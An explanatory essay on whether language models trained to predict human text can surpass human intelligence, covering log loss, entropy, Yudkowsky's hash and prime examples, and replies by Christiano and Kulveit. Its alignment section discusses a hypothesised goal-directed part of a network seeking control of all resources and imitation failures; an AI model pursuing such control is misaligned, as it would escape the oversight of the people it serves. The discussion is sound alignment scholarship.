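# Whether imperfect text predictors can stay at or below human cognitive level

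## Text prediction, human level, and why the question matters

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, adjusting the network until it gives high probabilities to the continuations that actually occurred. Chatbots and coding assistants begin this way. Because the model learns from mostly human writing, it is natural to expect it to be about as clever as the people who wrote it, or somewhat less. Others hold that predicting people well takes more intelligence than being one of them, so a good enough predictor would need superhuman intelligence. Real models predict imperfectly, and much of the dispute is about whether a network can fall well short of perfect prediction, become very useful anyway, and still stay at or below the human level.

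### How a base model learns

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field.

One run through the network is called a forward pass. The network turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in the largest. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and another step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants",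 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The network uses the same number of layers to predict the second half of a famous name as it does to predict the answer to a hard sum.

The training program then looks up the token that actually came next. The model does not have to pick a token, because the program computes a penalty only from the probability the model gave to the true one. The program shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The next prediction again starts from the real text, however poor the last one was.

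The penalty is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −log₂(0.25) = 2 bits. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10, and a certainty that turns out right costs nothing. Over a text of T tokens the average is

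$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives essentially the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log-probabilities that training maximises. The formula has no term for truth, good prose or sound reasoning. These improve the score only so far as they raise the probability of whatever the text's author wrote next.

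### Loss, entropy and the excess

Part of the loss is beyond the reach of any predictor. Suppose that after some opening phrase writers go on with "rain" half the time, and with "snow" and "fog" a quarter of the time each. A predictor that has exactly these probabilities pays 1 bit for "rain" and 2 bits for either of the others, so 1.5 bits on average. That figure is the entropy of the next word, the uncertainty in the text itself. Now take a model that has the probabilities slightly wrong, with a quarter on "rain", a quarter on "snow" and a half on "fog". It pays 2 bits, 2 bits and 1 bit respectively, which averages to 1.75. The extra 0.25 bits come from the model's error. The same split holds for whole texts, and Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, write it as

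$$L = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's. H is the entropy, and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess. Better training can shrink only the excess. A predictor with the true probabilities and unlimited computation would have none, and its log loss is the optimal loss.

Unfortunately, we can measure only the sum of the text's entropy and the model's own error. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, note that a model's average loss on real text therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy but doesn't show how far below that bound the entropy lies. They ran four models on web pages and found that the loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. Claude Shannon, the founder of information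 theory, had thought his 1951 experiments suggested that the entropy levels off at around 100 characters.

Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English at roughly 1 bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average model loss of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). At three or four characters per token, that is close to Shannon's estimate. But the 2.56 figure again combines the entropy of the text with the model's excess loss. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the losses of models of different sizes, offer a more indirect way to separate the two.

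### What "human level" can mean

At least four things go by this name, and an argument that moves from one to another without notice will go wrong.

The simplest measure of human level is accuracy at predicting tokens, and language models surpassed people on it some time ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess web text token by token. The people were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant.

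A newer comparison uses Shannon's own method, in which a person keeps guessing the next letter until it is right. Lavreniuk and colleagues tested 184 volunteers this way on sentences from Ukrainian news articles, all published after the tested models' training data ended. The guess counts give an upper bound on the entropy of about 1.20 bits per character, and a predictor that relied on the volunteers' rankings of the letters would score roughly the same. The best base models scored about 0.72. The human figure is uncertain because it depends on discarding the worst 65% of sessions; without that cut it would be 1.83, and with the worst 80% discarded it would be 0.90. The volunteers also saw text without punctuation, while the models had the original. People beat the models only if one keeps just the top tenth of sessions, where luck and looking up the answer would have the most effect. Some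 participants said they had been able to find the sentences online.

Breadth of knowledge explains much of this lead. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, compare the roughly 15 trillion words in the training data of Meta's Llama 3 with the 100 million at most that an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A reader who never learned that the city was Tupelo, or has forgotten it, will fail to predict the next word, however intelligent they are. They also note that a model can retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier in the same text, which human readers mostly cannot do. One sign of the gap is that, since about 2022, better predictors have become worse at accounting for how long people take to read each word, because they easily predict too many of the words that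 slow people down. Models therefore contain far more facts than any one person knows, though perhaps not more than all people know together, since people wrote the facts down.

Depth of reasoning is harder to define. It is roughly the length and difficulty of the chain of dependent steps that a person or system can complete to reach an answer not already in memory. People can use paper, take their time and reconsider. A base model that must produce the answer as the next token has only one forward pass, so the comparison depends heavily on whether the model may first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A model can also lower its log loss considerably without reasoning any more deeply, because predicting a token such as "Tupelo" requires only storage and retrieval.

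Finally, a better predictor of text is not necessarily a better writer. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicted text better than people do but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all the plausible ones. A predictor also uses capacity on any feature that improves its predictions, including features no reader would notice.

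There is a further reason, which has to do with how a model writes. It draws a token from its own probabilities, adds the token to the text and repeats, so its mistakes become part of what it continues. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a much-discussed essay by a long-standing writer on AI risk, illustrated this with chess commentary. Once the model has written that a player has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board, the rest of the analysis continues from a position that no chess book would describe. (Another commenter answered that human analysts misread positions too and simply go back and fix the error, which is a fair point if the model can do the same.)

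So the open question concerns reasoning and output. No single number will settle it, because current systems are above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes their abilities as "jagged" because they do very well on hard examinations and fail at some basic tasks.

### Why it matters for alignment

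Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. It is hard in large part because nobody knows how to write down human values precisely enough for a powerful system to pursue them safely. Imitation seems to avoid this difficulty, because a system that learns to do what people do would also learn their values from the examples, without anyone having to state them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the simplest version in *Against mimicry*, which describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its great appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not carry out an elaborate plot to seize power unless the user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a more general argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very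 few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, whereas training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* asked whether enough such agents, running much faster than people, could prevent others from building a dangerous AI.

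The points above concern behaviour, but the worry is about what produces it, and the training objective gives little guidance on that. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers there studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is next-token prediction at its most mechanical. They found that the network places the character count on a twisted curve in six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating it, which nobody could have inferred from the loss formula. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a competent imitator of human decisions would probably recover something like the planning process behind them, and a planner inside the network might have aims of its own.

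Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the version of this worry that bears most directly on human level from an earlier text by Yudkowsky. On this argument, very good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and which thoughts to think, and those choices need a goal, which is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with control of all available resources, so the part of the network that makes the choices will try to gain that control. Cohen and Hutter reply that making the next prediction accurate is a very short-term goal, and that nothing this part does has ever had a visible effect outside the computation it belongs to. A picture of the world in which its choices affect only that computation fits its whole history and is simpler than one in which they affect things on Earth, so it has no reason to act on the more complicated picture. I think this reply makes the danger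 less likely but doesn't challenge the premise that the network might contain something goal-directed and very capable.

If the machinery behind the imitation is about as capable as a person, a failure of imitation produces something like a badly behaved person, though perhaps one that runs fast and in many copies. If predicting people requires a mind much stronger than theirs, safety depends on the imitation holding up in situations the training text never covered. The forum post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* argues that an imitator's abilities should not generalise further than its alignment does, but concedes that getting the learned model to generalise properly "really is hard".

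An imperfect copy of a person is not necessarily a slightly weaker person, so imperfection helps less here than one might hope. Christiano illustrates this with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks them in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. On many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time, because the human sometimes fails but never stacks slowly. The robot's owner would rather it stacked the blocks slowly.

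### Base models and deployed models

Hardly anyone outside research uses a base model. A base model continues the text it is given and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, "does not answer you". In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) suggests getting a translation by giving the model an unfinished sentence to complete, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is". Developers turn a base model into a product by training it further, first on examples of instructions and good responses, and then usually with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well, whether or not a human would have written them.

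A deployed system that solves a problem no person could solve is weak evidence about what text prediction alone can produce. Bowman gives two reasons why human performance is no upper bound for language models. They train on far more text than any person reads, and many of them then go through reinforcement learning. Only the first reason applies to a base model. The sources of improvement have also changed since Bowman wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the prediction stage and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

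Most of the 2023 debate was about text prediction alone, although that year's chatbots had already had some reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky opens his essay by asking the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asks whether the task requires more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of that text had.

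## The argument that predicting human text takes more than human intelligence

Yudkowsky posted *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on 8 April 2023. GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, but Yudkowsky uses the name for any model trained to predict text. The essay responds to the argument that a model trained to imitate human text doesn't need abilities humans lack, and so cannot become smarter than the people it imitates. One reader commented that skilled Google engineers had made a similar argument, because "the internet itself is human-level intelligence", but changed their minds after hearing a single example, the one about hashes.

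That example depends on the difference between writing a plausible text and predicting a particular one. A person can write whatever comes to mind and it will be human text, but a predictor has to give a high probability to the words that person actually chose. Yudkowsky sees no reason why that should take only as much intelligence as the writer had.

### Primes and hashes

Yudkowsky first imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to pick the primes and multiply them. A model reads the product first, so it must factor the product to predict the primes. No known method can do this in reasonable time on an ordinary computer once the primes have several hundred digits. Yudkowsky says that GPT won't manage it for primes of any significant size.

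A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length, the plaintext, into a short string of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. Computing a hash takes almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable plaintext from it.

Suppose a program draws 256 random bits as its plaintext, computes their SHA-256 hash, and posts the hash followed by the plaintext, all in far less than a second. A model predicting the page has a loss of about 256 bits on the hash, as any predictor would, because the hash looks random and nothing earlier on the page hints at it. On the plaintext, a predictor that can't reverse the function has to spread its probability evenly over 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so its loss is another 256 bits, or 4 bits for each of 64 hexadecimal digits. A predictor with unlimited computation would hash every possible plaintext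 and keep those that match. Usually one, two or three match, and if SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the average loss on the plaintext is about 0.8 bits.

So a feasible predictor has a loss of about 512 bits on the pair, and an unlimited one has a loss of about 256. Since the optimal loss assumes unlimited computation, the difference counts as the model's excess loss, even though no computer that anyone could build would remove it. If the program had posted the plaintext first, an ordinary computer would have had a loss of 256 bits on the plaintext and none on the hash, which it could calculate. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, pointed out that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. A model that could reliably predict lists of logic circuits in which each circuit's output comes before its input could solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Shlomi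 thought a future GPT would almost certainly not be able to do this, because of its architecture and training rather than the loss function.

Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network can get a hash and its plaintext past the second just by making up a plaintext and hashing it. This contrast with prediction holds only when the first network writes both the hash and the plaintext. Christiano noted in the same comments that completing someone else's text so that it looks human is even harder than predicting it.

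### Text about things the writer did not choose

Few pages on the internet consist of hashes, but most of Yudkowsky's other examples are more ordinary. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers ran because they didn't know what would happen. A news story may report events that no human was smart enough to foresee. Yudkowsky credits the general idea to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who described text as the shadow of the processes that cause it, so that learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

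An early OpenAI experiment gives this argument some support. According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis, Alec Radford trained a model to predict the next character in a database of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model learned to track whether a review was angry or happy, which Radford had not designed it to do, because knowing the reviewer's mood made the next character easier to predict. This supports the claim that predicting text involves modeling its causes, but any human reader can tell an angry review from a happy one, so it doesn't support the claim that prediction takes more than human intelligence.

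Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* had made the causal argument more fully before Yudkowsky's essay. Nardo argues that predicting human text can take more than human ability because people write about things outside their own heads. Suppose the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Even if a person typed out the moves, a model with human chess ability would predict them worse than a model that played at Stockfish's level, and so would have a higher loss. Nardo is responding to the view that language models could know no more than the people who wrote their training text. On that view, a model could in principle predict the internet by modelling the humans who write it, and since they don't know the genome of the next pandemic virus, the model seems to have no need to know it either. Nardo suggests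 imagining instead that "the entire universe" wrote the internet and that humans are merely the parts of it that touch the keyboard.

Nardo counts a model as having learned chess if either some part of the network works as a chess engine or someone could use the model to build a short, fast engine. Such an engine would give the model the opening of a supposed Stockfish game and play whatever move it predicts. The second definition doesn't require looking inside the network, and it shows how a person could use an ability the model acquired for prediction. Nardo claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule out superhuman chess, not that any model will learn it, since the architecture may not be capable of it.

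Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares restate the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* describes a medical report in which a patient develops confusion and tremors, and the next words give the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor who wrote the report only had to copy down the test result, but the model has to predict it. The model assigns 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal". The correct word is "normal", so the model's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if it had been "elevated". Training then shifts the network slightly towards whatever favoured "normal".

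The doctor's task was easier mainly because the doctor had seen the result, not because it took less intelligence. If the earlier text leaves the ammonia level open, even an ideal predictor will continue to make errors on it. The example bears on intelligence only if the earlier text contains clues that doctors miss but that someone with a better theory of medicine would use. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, gives an example of this kind and credits Yudkowsky and Soares with the idea. Doctors write up patients with a new disease that nobody understands, including bat farmers who come in with a cough and later develop a fever. A crude model guesses "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving over many such histories, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease,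 which none of the doctors has.

The supplement's best example, in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, comes from astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night without working out the laws that govern the planets. Johannes Kepler later used those records to discover that the orbits are ellipses. A model trained only on texts from before 1601 would do better at predicting each entry in Brahe's journal the more accurately it predicted when Mars would appear to reverse direction across the sky, even though Brahe never found the law. In this case, the earlier entries do contain the clues needed for the prediction. The example also shows that "smarter than the writer" need not mean smarter than every human, since Kepler did find the law.

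### Text that depends on the writer's mind

The essay's remaining examples concern the thinking of the people who wrote the text. People make mistakes, and a model lowers its log loss by predicting which ones they will make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, errors included. She could guess every error correctly without being as error-prone as the person she plays.

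Time matters too. People write much of what is on the internet over hours or days, with revisions, and the model has to predict each token in one forward pass. Yudkowsky puts this at about 200 serial steps for GPT-4, "or however many layers it's got". A person might take an hour to write a rap battle that the model is supposed to predict as it goes along. (Commenters replied that people can also rap on the spot, though nobody improvises a physics paper.)

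Yudkowsky gives what he calls perhaps the simplest example. Somebody asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps reads your whole social media history, and gives "mongo" a 20% chance. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 for a predictor guessing five letters at random. Such a mind could also play you convincingly, but that would not make it exactly as smart as you. Yudkowsky says that GPTs are not at this level. The example is weaker than Brahe's journal in one respect, because nobody knows whether your past writing contains enough to single out "mongo". If your choice was close to random, no predictor could reach 20%, however intelligent it was.

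*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives a more recent example that is closer to ordinary reasoning. It asks the reader to predict the next token in a geometry passage about projecting from an axis to a line at infinity, and concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". This conclusion is more modest than Yudkowsky's, since the mathematician who wrote the passage presumably understood it too.

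### "Harder than being an actual human"

From these examples Yudkowsky concludes that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are training on a task harder than being an actual human. This claim drew more criticism than anything else in the essay. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, accepted that prediction does not stop at human intelligence but thought the comparison looked like "a type error", because predicting text is a task, which one can do badly or well, while being a human is more like a level of ability. Being a human can be treated as a task, since part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input, but then it has no upper limit either. Perfectly predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in a human eye would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet.

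Kulveit suggested that a fair comparison would have to specify how well each task must be done. For example, one could compare predicting visual input well enough to function as a typical person with predicting text as well as GPT-4 does. People can do only the first and GPT-4 only the second, so neither task is simply harder than the other.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he had meant only that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He agreed that doing GPT's task perfectly is not harder in principle than perfectly doing the tasks humans evolved to solve, and denied having said it was. Kulveit still thought that parts of Yudkowsky's reasoning did not support the conclusion.

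The argument resumed more than a year later, when readers of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, reviewed the posts of 2023. One reviewer complained that Yudkowsky had made a bold claim and then retreated to a modest one. Another saw no problem with the sentence, and read it as saying that the task is harder than being a human who performs it at a human level, as are practically all tasks, including playing chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky replied, "I affirm this as my intended reading."

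On that reading, the sentence is true but less striking than it first sounds. Nothing in the rules of chess stops a program from improving once it matches the best human player, so nobody expects it to stop there. Nothing in the task of predicting text stops a program at human level either. Kulveit was right that the wording invites readers to rank minds and that the examples don't provide such a ranking, but the engineers at Google were still wrong to expect a cap at human level.

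### Three claims

People who cite the essay may be defending any of three claims:

- **(a)** The training objective still rewards improvement above the human level.
- **(b)** A near-perfect predictor of human text would be superhuman.
- **(c)** Actual models will think in superhuman or inhuman ways.

Training rewards improvement above human level if there is at least one kind of text that a better-than-human reasoner would predict better. Stockfish games are one example, and case histories of a disease that no doctor understands are another. Hashes are a well-known example but a weaker one. A slightly better theory of planetary motion gives slightly better predictions of Brahe's journal, so small adjustments to a network can accumulate, whereas designers of hash functions try to ensure that partial progress brings no improvement. Two commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed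 about whether training could still reward progress on hashes. One held that even raising the chance of a correct answer from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ brings some benefit in principle. The other replied that training would in practice discard a strategy that succeeds so rarely, and the model would just predict each character according to its usual frequency.

Hashes are much better evidence that a near-perfect predictor would be superhuman, since a predictor that always came close to the optimal loss would be breaking SHA-256. But the predictor would have to be near-perfect on each kind of text, not just on average. Suppose a training set of 15 trillion tokens contained a million pairs like the one above. Breaking every hash would reduce a model's total loss by about 255 million bits, or 0.000017 bits per token, when average losses are 3 or 4 bits per token. A model could therefore come extremely close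 to the lowest possible average loss and still fail on every hash. If it must also do well on the rare, hard passages, the claim holds, and Christiano and Kulveit both accept that the task has no human ceiling in the limit. They disagree with Yudkowsky about what this implies for models far from that limit.

These examples don't show what actual models will be like. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw "literally no reason" to think that existing architectures could ever get so good at prediction, given realistic limits on their size and training data. Someone else answered that Yudkowsky had never said they would, only that imitating human text did not rule it out. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a 2023 forum post, says "mongo" shows only that the limit of performance is far superhuman. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim more than this in their supplement, where they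 answer the question *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* with "it isn't clear". The argument extends to actual models only if a network of realistic size can hold the abilities in question, and if training on the available text will find them before it runs out of easier ways to lower the loss.

Yudkowsky's essay argues that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because GPT's task is different from being a human as well as harder. He adds that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does not do it mainly by behaving like a handaxe. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly distinguishes the machinery needed to be one person from the machinery needed to predict many. These are reasons to expect some difference from human thinking, but its size depends on which methods a network can learn most easily, and copying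 the steps of human reasoning may be among the easiest.

The difficulty of the task adds little to the case that models think differently from humans. One reviewer of the essay suggested that it matters mainly that the task is different. An objective also doesn't determine the way of thinking it produces. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory of predictive coding, according to which the human brain also organises itself by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If the theory is right, a very similar objective produced human thought.

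The training data may matter as much as the objective. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a May 2023 post that builds on Nardo's argument, describes text as a log of human thoughts and imagines a model trained to predict brain scans instead. Its author grants that such a model might imitate human thinking better than today's models do, and perhaps also work more like a human mind internally.

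A model can also think in inhuman ways without being superhuman, and vice versa. A network can have the long memory for earlier words that Oh and Linzen describe, which is beyond people, without reasoning any better than people do. Conversely, a model that used only human methods of reasoning, but faster and with fewer mistakes, could outperform every person.

Researchers have tried something close to the Brahe example with real models. In a footnote to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies of language models trained on orbital trajectories. The models did not learn to apply Newtonian mechanics, even though the training objective would have rewarded it.

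## The reply that trained models are too far from perfect prediction

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano accepted almost all of the essay's claims about perfect prediction. He agreed that GPT is a predictor, and he expected it to think in ways very unlike humans and to become much smarter than a human in the limit. He disagreed about models that are nowhere near that limit. A model can keep improving at text prediction more or less indefinitely, and GPT-4 was far from the end of that process, so the difficulty of perfect prediction is little evidence of how capable GPT-4 was.

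Christiano made the same point about people. If evolution is a training process that scores organisms on genetic fitness, then nearly perfect fitness is probably harder to reach than nearly perfect log loss, but nobody concludes from this that humans must be superintelligent. Comparing the levels that people and GPT-4 have reached doesn't support Yudkowsky's wording either, because matching GPT-4's loss on text is probably much easier than doing as well as a human at the human task.

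One reader asked why a task's difficulty should stop mattering just because the model is far from the top. Christiano answered with a game.

### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Two people play rock-paper-scissors, and one of them sees the other's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. RSA is a widely used cipher, and nobody knows a practical way to break it without factoring a number hundreds of digits long. (The example needs a version of RSA that mixes random padding into each message. Otherwise each move would always produce the same ciphertext, and the player would only have to learn three of them.)

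A player with unlimited computation factors the number, decrypts every move and wins every round. Any other player facing an opponent who chooses at random is equally likely to win, draw or lose each round, so a trained network does no better than a child rolling a die. Christiano says that, by the standard of perfect play, this game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a policy that wins 33% of the time is not impressive, and in the ordinary sense of "hard" the game is easier than proving the theorem.

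The same thing happens if a language model has to predict the moves. Suppose its training text consists of encrypted moves, each followed by the move itself. The optimal loss is zero, because a predictor with unlimited computation could decrypt every move. A network that has learned only that there are three moves gives each a probability of one third, so its loss is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits per move. No small change to the weights brings the network closer to breaking RSA, so training doesn't reduce the loss, which is still 1.58 bits after a trillion games.

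Now suppose the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The network learns these frequencies, and its loss falls to about 1.57 bits. A player who relied on its predictions would choose paper every time and win 40% of the rounds. This small improvement comes entirely from the opponent's habits, and the remaining 1.57 bits, which make the task so hard, are unchanged.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider a program that stretches a secret key of k random bits into a much longer string of n bits that no feasible test can tell from noise. A predictor with unlimited computation is uncertain about only k bits. A predictor whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length has a loss of nearly n bits, hardly better than guessing. The best such predictor, counting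 both its loss and its own length, is also very short, so the string contains almost nothing for it to learn.

Experiments by Finzi and colleagues show that networks can fail to predict text even when no cryptography is involved. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, that all update together. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to read a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, without writing out the steps in between. With Rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly. With Rule 54, they kept improving as the researchers used more computation. With Rule 30, they made no progress, although an ordinary program computes the answer almost instantly. So a model can be far from optimal even when the problem is easy by ordinary standards.

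### Spending limited capacity

Jan Kulveit's objection, from the same comments, is about what a limited model does instead. Neither people nor GPTs, Kulveit writes, are trying to predict things with unlimited resources. They face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to divide limited computation so as to make the prediction error as small as possible. What the loss function would like a system to do therefore tells us very little about what it will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and this says little about their abilities, since nobody can do it. (Kulveit also offered a reader a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in theoretical computer science, within five minutes, and asked whether the offer had made the reader any smarter.)

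Two of Yudkowsky's examples look weaker if the predictor has limited capacity. A mind that had some chance of predicting "mongo" would probably not devote much capacity to it, because made-up words are very hard to model and a sensible mind has better uses for its resources. The other example is human error, which Yudkowsky says GPTs must predict and not merely imitate. Kulveit distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. Some schoolchildren always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so they get 45 for 52 − 17 instead of 35. The simplest way to predict their answers is to follow the same faulty rule. But if a child who knows the right method occasionally writes a 6 for a 5, predicting when that will happen would take something like the mind that predicts the lottery. A limited predictor will tend to copy the systematic errors by running a similar process and leave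 the random ones unpredicted.

The argument amounts to an allocation rule. Suppose a model could acquire some piece of machinery j, such as a fact, a habit of phrasing or a theory of planetary motion. Let f be the number of tokens per million on which it helps, Δ the average number of bits it saves on each of those tokens, and c the capacity it uses, counting both parameters and computation. Its value is the loss it saves per unit of capacity:

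$$v_j = \frac{f_j\,\Delta_j}{c_j}$$

A model that made the best use of its capacity would acquire machinery in descending order of value until it ran out of capacity. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Text | What the model would acquire | Tokens per million | Bits saved per token | Capacity needed | Bits saved per million tokens | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's subtraction | The children's faulty rule | 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
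| Nightly positions of Mars | A theory of its orbit | 200 | 2 | 40 | 400 | 10 |
| Hashes followed by plaintexts | A way to reverse the hash | 640 | 4 | 10³⁰ | 2,560 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |

A model with 30 units of capacity learns the children's rule and might use the remaining 20 for a rougher account of Mars. A model with 50 units learns both the rule and the full theory of Mars. Neither model makes progress on reversing the hashes, although doing so would save more than six times as many bits as the theory of Mars.

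The table also shows that the rule doesn't always favour copying people, so whether a limited model ends up thinking like the writer depends on the text. The children's answers come from a simple human procedure that takes little compute to run. Brahe got his figures by looking at the sky, which a text predictor can't do, and predicting them accurately takes the least compute with a theory that Brahe didn't have.

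Experiments support the idea that models fail to learn things that reduce the loss too little. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. When biographies made up 30% of the text or less, a model with 410 million parameters could complete almost none of these facts. At 40%, it got about 80% of them right. Below the threshold, more repetition barely helped. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that was 20% biographies, still scored close to zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the "marginal value" of capacity, arguing that a unit used for biographies lowered the total loss by less than a unit used for web text. They found similar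 thresholds when the task was to calculate the slope of a line through two points, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

Real training only approximates the rule. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. That order would match the rule if all skills reduced prediction error by about the same amount per use and took about the same resources to learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it derives how loss falls with model size and data. But *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions competing accounts of the order in which skills are learned, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

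If prerequisites matter, the number of units a skill takes depends on what the model has already learned. A model that has learned trigonometry from other text might need only 5 more units for the theory of Mars, which would raise the theory's value from 10 to 80. Rare and difficult text would then become worth learning much sooner than the table suggests. This is probably the best defense of Yudkowsky against Kulveit, though it doesn't apply to the hashes.

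### The limit and the technology in front of us

Zack Davis's dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, from 2023, contains the clearest statement of what the two sides disagree about. Its characters are Doomimir, who thinks humanity has made no progress on alignment, and Simplicia, who thinks language models give some reason for hope. Doomimir says that predicting text written by many people over a long time requires superhuman capabilities, and brings up the hash pairs. "In the limit—" he begins, and Simplicia interrupts. She agrees that a superintelligence able to crack SHA-256 would have a lower loss. But she is trying to make sense of "the technology in front of us" and to decide what to do with it over the next month, year or decade. ("If we have a decade," says Doomimir.)

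Simplicia thinks it matters here that deep learning is learning to get from "I spilled something" to "find sponge, pick up the sponge", rather than cracking hashes. Her example is SayCan, a system in which a language model turns a vague request into a list of steps for a robot. She argues that the model learned such steps from data about how people do things, rather than by searching through possible plans. She adds that when base models fail to mimic people, they also fail to do anything useful. For example, they sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over, which a trivial program could also do.

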